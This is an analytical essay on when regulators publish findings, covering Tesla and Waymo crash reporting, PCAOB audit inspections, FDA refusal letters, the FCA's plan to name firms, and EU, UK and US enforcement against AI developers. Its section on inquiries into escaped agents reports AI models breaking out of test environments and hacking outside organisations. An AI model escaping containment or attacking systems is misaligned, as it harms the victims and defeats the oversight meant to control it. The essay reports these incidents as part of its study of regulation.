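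US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in June 2026 why it allows Tesla to redact its crash narratives, since the agency appears to have the power to reject Tesla's secrecy claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Consumer Reports also objected to the redactions in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. The judge's ruling makes it harder to force Tesla to release its narratives through records requests, but it doesn't require other companies to claim secrecy, and most do not.

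Tesla makes the same confidentiality claim in investigations, so readers can see what the regulator asked and when, but not what it learned. In August 2025 NHTSA noted that one reply had no public version because Tesla wanted all of it kept confidential (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). The next month the agency asked Tesla why it had reported many crashes several months late (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Tesla then requested confidentiality for marked parts of its answer to that audit too (Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). In November 2026 Tesla's public answer to 21 questions about the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, contained no information, according to Rivers (*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, 2026).

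### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its crash narratives and files recalls readily. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after some drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). It was Waymo's fourth recall in 28 months (WFTV, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue*, 2026).

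Five months later Waymo filed two more recalls. One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. Days earlier California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways and called the cars an imminent hazard, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Three of the cars had driven into closed zones near Burlingame. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 entries into closed lanes in the new freeway filing, which offered no final remedy.

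NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier Waymo update worked. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 because its cars had broken the rules around school buses, and the agency says most of the incidents it is now examining happened after that fix was complete, CBT News reported.

Waymo's six recalls do not show that it is less safe than a company with none, because its growing fleet meets more unusual situations and a company that patches its software quietly would have a cleaner record. But the repeated recalls suggest a limit to what a recall can fix. Replacing a faulty airbag ends the problem. When software misreads a closed lane, the fault may lie in how it interprets road works in general, so an update that handles the known cases may not handle new ones.

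NHTSA's published analysis of Autopilot described a fault in the whole system, a mismatch between what the car could do and how loosely it supervised the driver. The remedy was five changes. A rule aimed at the system would judge those changes by the crash rate afterwards, which the agency's request for mileage data could have made possible, and would publish the result. California took a blunter approach with both Cruise and Waymo by restricting where their cars could drive. This protects the public from faults nobody has identified yet, but it also prevents useful trips.

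Crash data alone would not have revealed Waymo's problem. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, and a car can pass a stopped school bus without crashing. The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report such incidents, along with the miles they drive.

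## When to publish: audit inspections, drug refusals and firms under investigation

When NHTSA opens an investigation, it names the carmaker the same day. In February 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA as Britain's financial conduct regulator in 2013, proposed doing the same to more of the firms it supervises. It dropped the core of the plan thirteen months later. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, publishes some of its criticisms only if the firm fails to fix the problem within a year. The FDA's refusal of a new drug is a finished decision, but until 2025 the agency mostly left companies to describe refusals themselves.

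### A year to put things right

Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors check a selection of each firm's audits and examine its quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and monitors its auditors. The board always publishes the first part of the inspection report, which covers faults in particular audits. The second part covers quality control. According to a PCAOB staff publication, section 104(g)(2) of the act keeps those criticisms private if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report.

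During those 12 months the board's staff and the firm discuss the firm's fixes, often at length if the firm is large. The board then judges each criticism separately. If it finds the firm's efforts unsatisfactory, it tells the firm, which can ask the SEC to review the decision in private. If the firm doesn't ask, or the SEC doesn't object, the board publishes the original criticism. The PCAOB also keeps a public list of the firms that failed to satisfy it.

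Section 6(b) gives a manufacturer notice and a chance to object whether or not it repairs anything, whereas the PCAOB's rule keeps criticism of an audit firm's quality controls private only if the firm fixes the problems.

The company in the compliance example can spend 20 million to obey a rule, or risk a 10 percent chance of a 50 million fine and a 300 million reputational penalty. Once inspectors have caught it, conditional publication gives it a strong reason to fix the problem, because spending 20 million avoids the 300 million penalty. If the regulator had published at once, the company would gain less from the repair because much of the damage would already be done. Before an inspection, however, the company knows it can fix the problem later. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (50 + 20) = 7 million, less than the 20 million cost of complying, so it waits. Under mandatory publication,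 the expected loss would be 0.1 × (50 + 300) = 35 million, so it would comply from the start.

Conditional publication therefore speeds up repairs but weakens deterrence. Weaker deterrence matters less in auditing than in most fields because the PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year, so few weaknesses should go unseen for long. The rule would work badly for a regulator like OSHA, which inspects few workplaces in any year.

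### What happened when the board published

The board first used this power against one of the four largest audit firms in October 2011, when it released its criticisms of Deloitte & Touche from a May 2008 report on the previous year's inspection. Among other things, inspectors thought some of the firm's auditors accepted the word of clients' managers too readily. Deloitte's 12 months to address the criticisms ended in May 2009, so the public learned that it had failed to do so more than two years after the deadline.

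The PCAOB warned readers not to conclude too much from a release in its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*. The decision concerns only what the firm did in the 12 months it had to fix the problems, so it doesn't cover later fixes or how the firm compares with its rivals. A company choosing an auditor in 2011 would have wanted to know about both.

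Audit firms do seem to lose business after this kind of publicity. In *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, Nagy (2014) found that firms lost market share after the board released its criticisms. Most of these firms were small, and their clients can change auditors more easily than a multinational can.

The best evidence on Deloitte comes from an earlier case. In December 2007 the board censured the firm, fined it $1 million over a single audit, and published the order. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015) found that Deloitte then had more trouble keeping and attracting clients, and that its fees grew more slowly than before. They found no change in the quality of its audits, though they could have missed a modest improvement because researchers have to infer audit quality from clients' accounts. Even so, the study is a reason not to treat a reputational penalty as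 proof of reform.

On February 3, 2025, the PCAOB released quality control criticisms of Deloitte and of Grant Thornton, a smaller firm, from their 2021 inspections. It was the fourth time in a row for both, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues*. The delay between inspection and publication weakens this as evidence that the threat of publication doesn't work. If the board took as long over the earlier reports, the first of the four came out only after the 2021 inspections, so the firms could not have reacted to its publication before then.

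The long wait also makes it hard to interpret a lack of published criticism. If a firm has none for a given year, the inspectors may have found nothing, the firm may have fixed everything, or the board and the SEC may still be deciding. A regulator could show readers whether a decision is pending by publishing the date on which each firm's 12 months end and, later, a one-line result.

The 12-month rule is part of the statute, so the board can't change it alone, but the board has been changing the standard that firms must meet. In May 2024 it adopted a new standard, QC 1000, which the SEC approved that September in its *Order Granting Approval of QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024). In June 2026 the PCAOB (2026) proposed to amend QC 1000.

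### Drug refusals as the companies told them

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the reasons. The company may run another trial or correct its manufacturing and apply again. For decades the FDA treated these letters as confidential while an application remained unapproved, so patients, doctors and investors depended on what the company chose to announce.

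FDA staff could compare the agency's letters declining to approve drugs with the press releases about them. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015) covers all 61 applications for which the agency's drug centre first issued such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. Of these, 48 were for conventional drugs and 13 for biological products, according to *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015). Lurie and colleagues divided each letter, and any press release about it, into separate statements on seven subjects, then counted how many statements in the letter had a match in the press release.

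| What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters followed by no press release | 18% |
| Letters whose press release matched none of the FDA's statements | 21% |
| FDA statements that appeared in press releases | 14% |
| FDA statements on efficacy that appeared | 16% |
| FDA statements on safety that appeared | 15% |
| FDA requests for a new clinical trial that companies disclosed | 59% |
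| Reports of higher death rates that companies disclosed | 1 of 7 |

In about four out of ten refusals, the company gave the public none of the FDA's reasons. *The many problems of the research enterprise* (Doshi, 2015) points out that no company published the refusal letter itself.

The 14 percent figure makes the companies look worse than they may have been, because it gives a remark about labelling the same weight as a remark about deaths. A refusal letter can make dozens of points, some of them minor, and nobody would expect a short press release to repeat them all. The figures on deaths and new trials are more serious. Six of the seven companies whose FDA letters noted a higher death rate with their drug left this out of their announcements, though any patient would consider it important. Companies were much more likely to mention that they needed a new trial, perhaps because investors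 would have noticed the delay anyway.

Companies also chose whether to announce a refusal. The Rheumatologist reported that they were more likely to issue a press release when the drug was the first in a new class. Barbara Mintzes, a pharmacy professor at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that the FDA's refusal letters mattered most when they concerned a new use for a drug already on sale. Doctors can still prescribe such a drug for the refused use, and a press release that omits the FDA's reasons doesn't inform them about the risk.

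Herder (2018), in *Reviving the FDA's Authority to Publicly Explain*, complained that the agency's transparency projects still covered only the drugs it approved. The public could read why the FDA considered those drugs safe and effective, but almost nothing about the drugs it did not approve.

### The FDA publishes its letters

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters it had sent between 2020 and 2024, citing the 2015 study as a reason. All the letters concerned products the agency had later approved, and it had already posted many of them among its approval records, which limited how much the release revealed. In September 2025 it released 89 more, including letters about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them.

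The second step raises a harder legal question. FDA regulations restrict what the agency may reveal about an application it has not approved, and Lurie told reporters in 2015 that publishing the letters would probably require changing those regulations. The lawyers Karst and Torrente described that study as the next step in a campaign to release the letters at the expense of exemptions in freedom of information law. The FDA blacks out trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing, but a company may define those more broadly than the agency does.

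The commercial objection is serious because a detailed refusal shows competitors which approach failed and what kind of trial the FDA wants instead, knowledge that the first company paid for. But the same knowledge spares patients from a second trial of an approach that has already failed. Lurie and colleagues listed better-informed drug development among the benefits of publication, according to PharmaTimes' *Drugmakers omit detail on FDA drug rejections, study finds*.

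Companies might also object that a letter describes a problem they are about to fix. If the PCAOB's rule applied to drugmakers, a company that fixed the problem within a year would keep its letter private. This would be reasonable for a fault in a factory that hasn't yet shipped anything, but not for a drug already on sale for another use, because patients would be exposed to the risk while the finding stayed secret.

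Publishing at the decision has one clear advantage over publishing earlier, which is that the FDA has by then reviewed the whole application and reached a conclusion, so the letter can't mislead readers in the way an unproven allegation can. The company can still dispute the reasoning, and readers can compare the two accounts.

### Naming firms at the start

The FCA wanted to announce investigations much sooner. Under a policy dating from 2001, it announced an investigation only in exceptional circumstances and did not ordinarily confirm one even after the firm had disclosed it. In 2022 a parliamentary committee recommended more openness after examining the British Steel Pension Scheme, whose members had lost money by following bad advice to transfer their pensions.

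In *Our Enforcement Guide and publicising enforcement investigations* (2024), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed changing its test for announcing an investigation to whether the announcement would serve the public interest. It argued that penalties deter less the later they come after the misconduct. An early announcement would also show other firms what conduct worried the regulator, and might bring forward witnesses. The FCA planned to state each time that it had not yet decided whether anyone had broken a rule, and to announce when it closed a case without action. It would not usually name individuals.

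Consumer groups and campaigners for whistleblowers supported the FCA's plan, and in its *FIC submission to CP24/2* (2024) the Financial Inclusion Centre called for much greater transparency. But 104 of the 133 responses came from firms, trade bodies and their advisers, and most of those opposed naming more regulated firms. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, noted that the FCA had admitted the plan might harm the firms it named but left that harm out of its list of factors to consider. The FCA also proposed giving firms only one day's notice.

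The most damaging figure came from the FCA itself, which had ended about 65 percent of its enforcement cases without action. The investigations it closed in 2023/24 had lasted an average of 42 months. On that record, if the FCA named 100 firms, about 65 would spend years under suspicion without any finding against them. Closing a case doesn't prove that the firm did nothing wrong, since a regulator may lack evidence or have more urgent cases, but a firm that loses its customers during the investigation is harmed whatever the reason for closing it.

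In February 2025, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, published *Naming and shaming: how not to regulate*. The report concluded that the FCA had made no convincing case for the change and had consulted the industry badly. The FCA had told the committee that 56 percent of cases ended without action, according to UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way* (2025). This press notice doesn't explain why the figure differs from the 65 percent in the FCA's papers, but by either figure most investigations led to no penalty.

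The committee also criticised the FCA for refusing to publish a cost-benefit analysis. The FCA said it produced these only for rules and guidance on rules. Witnesses feared that Britain would become an outlier, though the FCA had pointed to similar policies at the British competition, communications and energy regulators and at Singapore's financial regulator. Freshfields' *FCA publicity consultation* adds that the FCA had ignored the committee's request in April 2024 to pause while the committee investigated.

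By then the FCA had already partly retreated. Its *Greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2024), published that November, made harm to the firm central to the test and extended the notice to ten business days, plus two more before publication. The FCA also tried to show that little would change. It supervised 42,000 firms and opened formal investigations into only 10 to 12 of them a year. Of its 41 open investigations into regulated or listed companies, 23 were already public, 15 of them because the company had disclosed them. Another 15 were likely to stay private for longer. The FCA thought it might have named the firm in seven of these, and six of those seven already had a public record of action by the regulator.

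These figures reassured few critics and weakened the FCA's own case. If the new test would reveal only a handful of cases, it could add little deterrence, and the firms had reason to ask why the FCA needed it.

### What publicity costs a firm

Firms said that an announcement would do irreversible damage. The FCA answered that share prices often don't move when it announces regulatory action, and that in its experience they fall mainly when investors learn the firm may have to pay large sums in compensation.

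Armour and colleagues' study of 40 sanctions is still the best British evidence on the size of the damage. The table gives the study's averages as a percentage of each company's market value.

| | All 40 cases | Customers or investors harmed (26) | Only outsiders harmed (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Reputational loss | 1.41 | 2.31 | None detected |

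For a company worth 10 billion pounds, the averages for all cases come to a fine of 15 million, compensation of 12 million and a reputational loss of 141 million. The reputational loss is about nine times the fine, and about five times the combined fine and compensation that the company has to pay.

Companies that harmed outsiders paid higher fines relative to their size than companies that cheated their own customers. The companies that harmed outsiders suffered no measurable reputational loss, so changing the publication date will add little to their penalty.

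Armour and colleagues also found no link between the size of the fine and the reputational loss, so the damage seems to come from news of the misconduct. Larger companies lost a smaller share of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them. Losses were greater after the financial crisis began in 2007. Companies differed widely from the averages, though. Half paid no more than about 0.01 percent of their value, and a few paid far more.

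The study covers only companies that were eventually sanctioned, so it can't show what happens to a firm that the regulator names and then clears. It does have some evidence on early news, from cases in which information leaked before the announcement. The researchers first excluded 28 such cases, then added 11 of them back, combining the share price falls on the day of the leak and the day of the announcement. The average fall barely changed, from 1.68 to 1.61 percent. Guilty firms apparently lose about the same in total whether the news comes in one piece or two, so for them early publication mainly brings the loss forward.

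The main problem with announcing investigations is the harm to firms that did nothing wrong. Grant Thornton UK's *Increased transparency in enforcement* examined announcements by Britain's competition regulator and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.8 percent within a day and 1.7 percent within three. The three-day fall is almost identical to the one Armour and colleagues measured after a proven breach. The two samples involve different regulators and different kinds of misconduct, so the match may be a coincidence. But it fits the firms' complaint that investors treat an announcement as a sign of guilt, whatever caveats the regulator attaches.

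Grant Thornton then applied its percentages to the five largest listed firms that the FCA regulates, worth about 51 billion pounds on average. A fall of 1.7 percent would reduce such a firm's market value by nearly 870 million pounds. That probably overstates the typical loss, since larger companies tend to lose a smaller share of their value. Many small firms have no traded shares, but respondents to the FCA feared that these firms would lose customers or lenders before they could clear their names.

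### What the FCA kept

The FCA dropped the public interest test in March 2025, and its final policy took effect on June 3. The FCA's *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025) keeps the exceptional circumstances test for regulated firms and adds three situations in which the regulator may comment publicly on investigations.

The FCA can now name a business that it suspects of operating without authorisation, or of a criminal offence linked to unregulated activity, if the announcement would warn consumers or help the investigation. More than 60 percent of its investigations into firms concern unregulated businesses. The FCA can tell a regulated bank to stop selling a product while it investigates, but it has few such powers over an unauthorised dealer, so a public warning may be the only protection customers get. Most respondents accepted this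 exception. An announcement could still harm an innocent business, and the FCA has promised to consider that risk each time.

The FCA can also confirm an investigation that the firm, an affiliated company or a public body has already disclosed. This exception covers many investigations. On June 1, 2025, the FCA had 40 open investigations into regulated, listed or publicly traded firms, and 22 were already public, 14 of them because the firm had disclosed them. Under the old policy, a firm could describe its case in its own words while the FCA normally stayed silent. Luxembourg's authority had to do the same when Amazon announced its fine.

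The FCA can describe an investigation without naming the firm, to educate others or encourage compliance. About two thirds of the responses to the second consultation supported this. Some respondents warned that anonymity can spread the damage to other firms, citing 2014, when news of a review of life insurance unsettled the shares of many insurers, including ones the regulator wasn't examining. The FCA accepted the risk and said it would weigh the effect on the rest of the industry in each case.

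It also proposed to stop using private warnings, letters in which it expressed concern about a firm's conduct without deciding whether the firm had broken a rule. Just under half of those who commented agreed, partly because the warnings were less transparent than its other tools.

The FCA argued that its original plan had become less risky. Five recent investigations had ended with a public result in under 16 months, and none of the investigations into regulated firms opened since April 2023 had closed without action. The lack of cases closed without action is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cases that finish first are often the simplest and have the best evidence, and a regulator tends to drop a doubtful case only after a long search. The Lords committee's objection will lose its force only if there are still no such closures once the slower cases have finished.

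The FCA has promised to report each year how many investigations it publicised and then closed without action. For now, most of these will involve unauthorised businesses or cases that had already become public, so the count will be weak evidence of what would happen if the regulator named ordinary banks and insurers at the start of an investigation.

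## What is published today when an AI developer is investigated

Britain's FCA has a written test for when it will confirm an investigation. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of AI models since August 2, 2026, but its procedural rules contain no such test. Most of what the public knows about its first inquiries came from the companies under scrutiny or from journalists' unnamed sources.

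Regulators in Italy, Britain and the United States have published more about AI products, mostly under older privacy and consumer protection laws. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to publish their safety plans but let them report accidents to the state in confidence.

### The Commission's powers over AI models

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT or Claude, can do many tasks, and developers can build it into many products. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot. The company that develops a model or system and places it on the market is its provider.

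The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or a model acting outside human control. These providers must report serious incidents to the regulator, but the Act does not require them to tell the public.

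These duties began in August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, could only engage with companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can now demand documents, test a model, order changes and restrict sales. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros. Unlike Clearview AI, the largest developers have European customers they want to keep, so they can't easily ignore a fine.

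### Who sees what during a case

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for fining a model provider and took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Commission can request information and test a model before it formally opens a case. At that stage, it can also keep a model off the market if it sees a risk of serious damage and makes an initial finding that the provider broke the law. The regulation doesn't require it to announce any of these steps or the opening of a case.

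The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can also ask to see the Commission's file. It receives every document the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, apart from the authorities' internal papers, but they may not show it to their client. Nobody may use the documents outside the case and related court proceedings, so a provider can't give them to the press to support its side.

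If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case if the provider gave it misleading information or broke a binding commitment, or if the model's risks change significantly.

No article of the regulation requires the Commission to publish the preliminary findings, the fine or the closing decision. The AI Act itself provides only that information on fines also goes to the AI Board, a body of national representatives, according to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 101*. Under the EU treaties, a decision addressed to one company takes effect when the Commission notifies that company, so the Commission does not have to publish it in the official journal. Anyone can request the document under the EU's access law, but the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding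 public interest in disclosure.

The regulation doesn't forbid publication either. It lets the Commission set a deadline for a company to mark the parts of a decision it considers confidential, which makes most sense if the Commission expects others to read the decision.

The rules on confidentiality claims are stricter than those that let Tesla black out almost all its crash narratives. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe in plain terms what it removed. If the company doesn't do so in time, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission and the company disagree about a claim, the company has a week to object, and the Commission must then wait at least another week before disclosing anything. These steps delay disclosure by at least about two weeks, compared with the roughly 50 days for which a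 manufacturer can hold up a warning under section 6(b). A provider could also go to court.

Article 78 of the AI Act adds a general duty of confidentiality that protects trade secrets, source code and "inspections, investigations or audits", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 78*. The protection for investigations gives the Commission a reason to stay silent even when the company has no secret to protect. But the duty concerns information that officials obtain in their work, and it doesn't clearly prevent them from naming a company or stating the outcome of a case.

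The Commission could stay silent for years. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each information request or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. It could fine a company as late as July 2036 for conduct in July 2026, or later if the case goes to court.

### Two publication rules for the same company

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under it, the AI Office also supervises most AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT, as well as AI features in the largest online platforms and search engines. A new Article 75d requires the office to publish its decisions about these systems, including the names of the parties, the main content and any penalty, while taking account of confidential information.

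That wording closely follows Article 80 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The table compares what each set of rules requires the Commission to publish.

| Step in a case | AI models | AI systems the AI Office supervises | Largest online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Opening of the case | No duty | No duty | No duty |
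| Preliminary findings | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Commitments made binding | No duty | Must publish | Must publish |
| Finding of a breach, with any fine | No duty | Must publish | Must publish |
| Closing without a breach | No duty | Must publish | Must publish |

For AI systems, the last row depends on a close reading of Articles 75c and 75d. Article 75d covers all decisions under Article 75c, which includes the power to close a case without finding a breach. A company that the AI Office clears should therefore get a published decision.

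The Commission can publish more than the law requires. Under the Digital Services Act, it announced its case against the social network X in December 2023 and summarised its preliminary findings in July 2024, although it didn't have to publish either. In December 2025 it announced a fine of 120 million euros. It could do the same for AI models, but a developer can't count on that. In the compliance inequality, q is close to 1 for a breach in a chatbot and unknown for a breach in the model behind it.

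The difference is hard to justify, since the most dangerous failures are likely to start in the model. Article 75d requires publishing only the main content of a decision and already allows for confidential information, so the same wording would work for models, despite the possible objection that a decision about a model might help attackers. Currently, a company that wants to avoid publicity has a reason to argue that a fault lies in its model rather than its product.

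In October 2026 the Commission published a draft regulation on procedure for AI systems, covering access to the file, business secrets and time limits for fines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies would get access to the file only through outside advisers, and six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year limit for fines, again with a ceiling of ten years. Consultation closed on November 9, and the Commission planned to adopt the text by the end of the year. The duty to publish is already in the Act, so it doesn't depend on the draft.

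National authorities enforce the Act for other AI systems, and each country sets its own penalties within the limits of Article 99. The Omnibus confirmed that these penalties may include warnings and "non-monetary measures". One country could therefore treat publication as a sanction, as France does in data protection, while another keeps similar findings private.

### The inquiries into escaped agents

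In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On July 30 Anthropic said that its Claude models had hacked into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said the next day that both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

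The Commission first used its new powers within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission confirmed the number on September 1 but did not name the companies. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, but gave no details of the discussions about the hacks (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

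Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes two sets of requests, one on copyright to the 30 or more companies and one on security to a smaller group of advanced developers. The news site Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received the security questions. None had answered by the time it published, so outsiders couldn't tell who had received them.

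In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the subjects of the requests, again without naming the developers. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that they included whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the inquiry concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The table groups the information by how it became public.

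| Date in 2026 | How it became public | What people learned |
|---|---|---|
| July | Company disclosure | OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face |
| July 30 | Company disclosure | Anthropic's models hacked three organisations |
| July 31 | Officials, to reporters | Both companies had briefed the Commission beforehand |
| September 1 | Commission statement | More than 30 unnamed AI companies had received requests |
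| October 9 and 14 | Virkkunen's speeches | The subjects of the requests |
| October 14 | Euronews report | The two companies' first, voluntary documents had not satisfied the AI Office |
| December 4 | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg | Formal cases could open in December or January |
| December 4 | Commission spokesperson | The Commission was assessing replies from both companies |

The spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", according to TNW's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). As of early December, the Commission had not announced a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. By confirming what the press had already reported, it did roughly what the FCA's new policy allows.

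Some of the leaked details matter more than the confirmed ones. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know whether the hacks had affected organisations in the EU. They also suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk properly, even though the AI Act exempts research and lawyers doubt that it covers events during testing. The companies can't answer an allegation that exists only in an anonymous briefing, and the Commission has not had to defend it.

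Every developer that tests agents needs to know what the research exemption covers. If the Commission decides that the exemption applies and closes the cases, its rules don't require it to publish the reasons. If it doesn't publish them, other developers won't be able to read them, just as other companies could not read the 127 pages behind Amazon's fine.

The record is also weak evidence about whether publicity discourages disclosure. Both companies announced the incidents themselves, just before the Commission gained the power to fine them. They may have done so because the victims knew or they expected the news to come out anyway. The Commission now has a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, which doesn't depend on companies coming forward, but it treats those reports as confidential too.

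### Italy's decision on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, published its findings about ChatGPT at two stages. The first was in March 2023, when it announced a temporary order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked access from Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after it had added an age check, a clearer explanation of how it used personal data and a form for objecting to the use of that data in training.

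The authority announced its final decision in December 2024. It fined OpenAI 15 million euros and found, among other things, that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not notified the authority of a data breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet explaining how ChatGPT collects data and how people can object. OpenAI had to agree the campaign's content with the authority. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the period in question, and appealed. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine.

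An ordered campaign tells the affected people what they can do, which a press release about a fine doesn't. It is also harder to undo, because the state can repay a fine that a court annuls, but nobody can withdraw six months of advertising. A regulator that orders a campaign should therefore expect a court to consider suspending it during an appeal.

The clearest change in OpenAI's conduct came in April 2023, twenty months before the final decision, so the decision cannot explain it. Publicity may have contributed to the change, but OpenAI had also lost access to a national market and could regain it by making specific changes.

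### Two kinds of publication in Britain

The ICO published both the start and the end of a case about Snap's chatbot, My AI. In October 2023 it announced a preliminary enforcement notice. It provisionally thought that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's risks to users' privacy, including children's, but stressed that it had not reached a conclusion. Snap then revised its risk assessment. In May 2024 the ICO closed the case because it was satisfied that Snap now complied, and it later published its decision.

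Snap spent about seven months under public suspicion, while the FCA's investigations lasted 42 months on average. The case ended with a reasoned decision, from which other developers could learn what an adequate risk assessment contained. It doesn't show that the announcement caused the improvement, since Snap was also threatened with an order to stop using the data.

In October 2026 the ICO published a report on changes that ten AI model developers had made. Companies may cooperate more readily with a report that doesn't single them out. But readers can check a change, or compare developers, only where the report names the company that made the change.

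### American orders that can disappear

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) normally keeps its investigations confidential. The public learned of its 2023 inquiry into OpenAI because the *Washington Post* obtained the agency's demand for information. When a case ends in a settlement, the FTC publishes its complaint and the proposed order, names the company and takes public comments for 30 days before making the order final. The company usually neither admits nor denies the allegations.

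In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases at once. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 and tell past subscribers about the settlement. Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews, agreed to stop selling any service for generating them. According to the complaint, some subscribers had used the tool to produce thousands of reviews containing false information. Two of the five commissioners voted against the Rytr case, arguing that the company had not deceived anyone itself.

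One of the two, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the agency reopened the Rytr order and set it aside, saying the complaint had not met the legal requirements and the order burdened innovation.

As with the end of OSHA's press release policy, a new administration reversed an enforcement decision without any change in the law. But the FTC published the original complaint, the dissents and its reasons for the reversal, so outsiders can judge whether the first decision about Rytr or the second was right. The reversal still weakens the lesson for other companies, because a firm that builds a similar tool may reasonably conclude that the rule will last only as long as the current commissioners stay in office.

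### What California and New York publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

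Incident reports are not made public. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports from the state's public records act, along with the summaries that large developers send the state about risks from models they use internally. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but only in anonymous and aggregated form.

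The definition of an incident also limits which events the state learns about. It covers, for example, losing control of a model when that causes death or injury. A model hacking another company without hurting anyone might not count, although some forms of deception by a model count even without an injury.

The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law for up to one million dollars per violation. The lawsuit would normally be public and name both the company and the alleged breach. A settlement might reveal less, depending on its terms.

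New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

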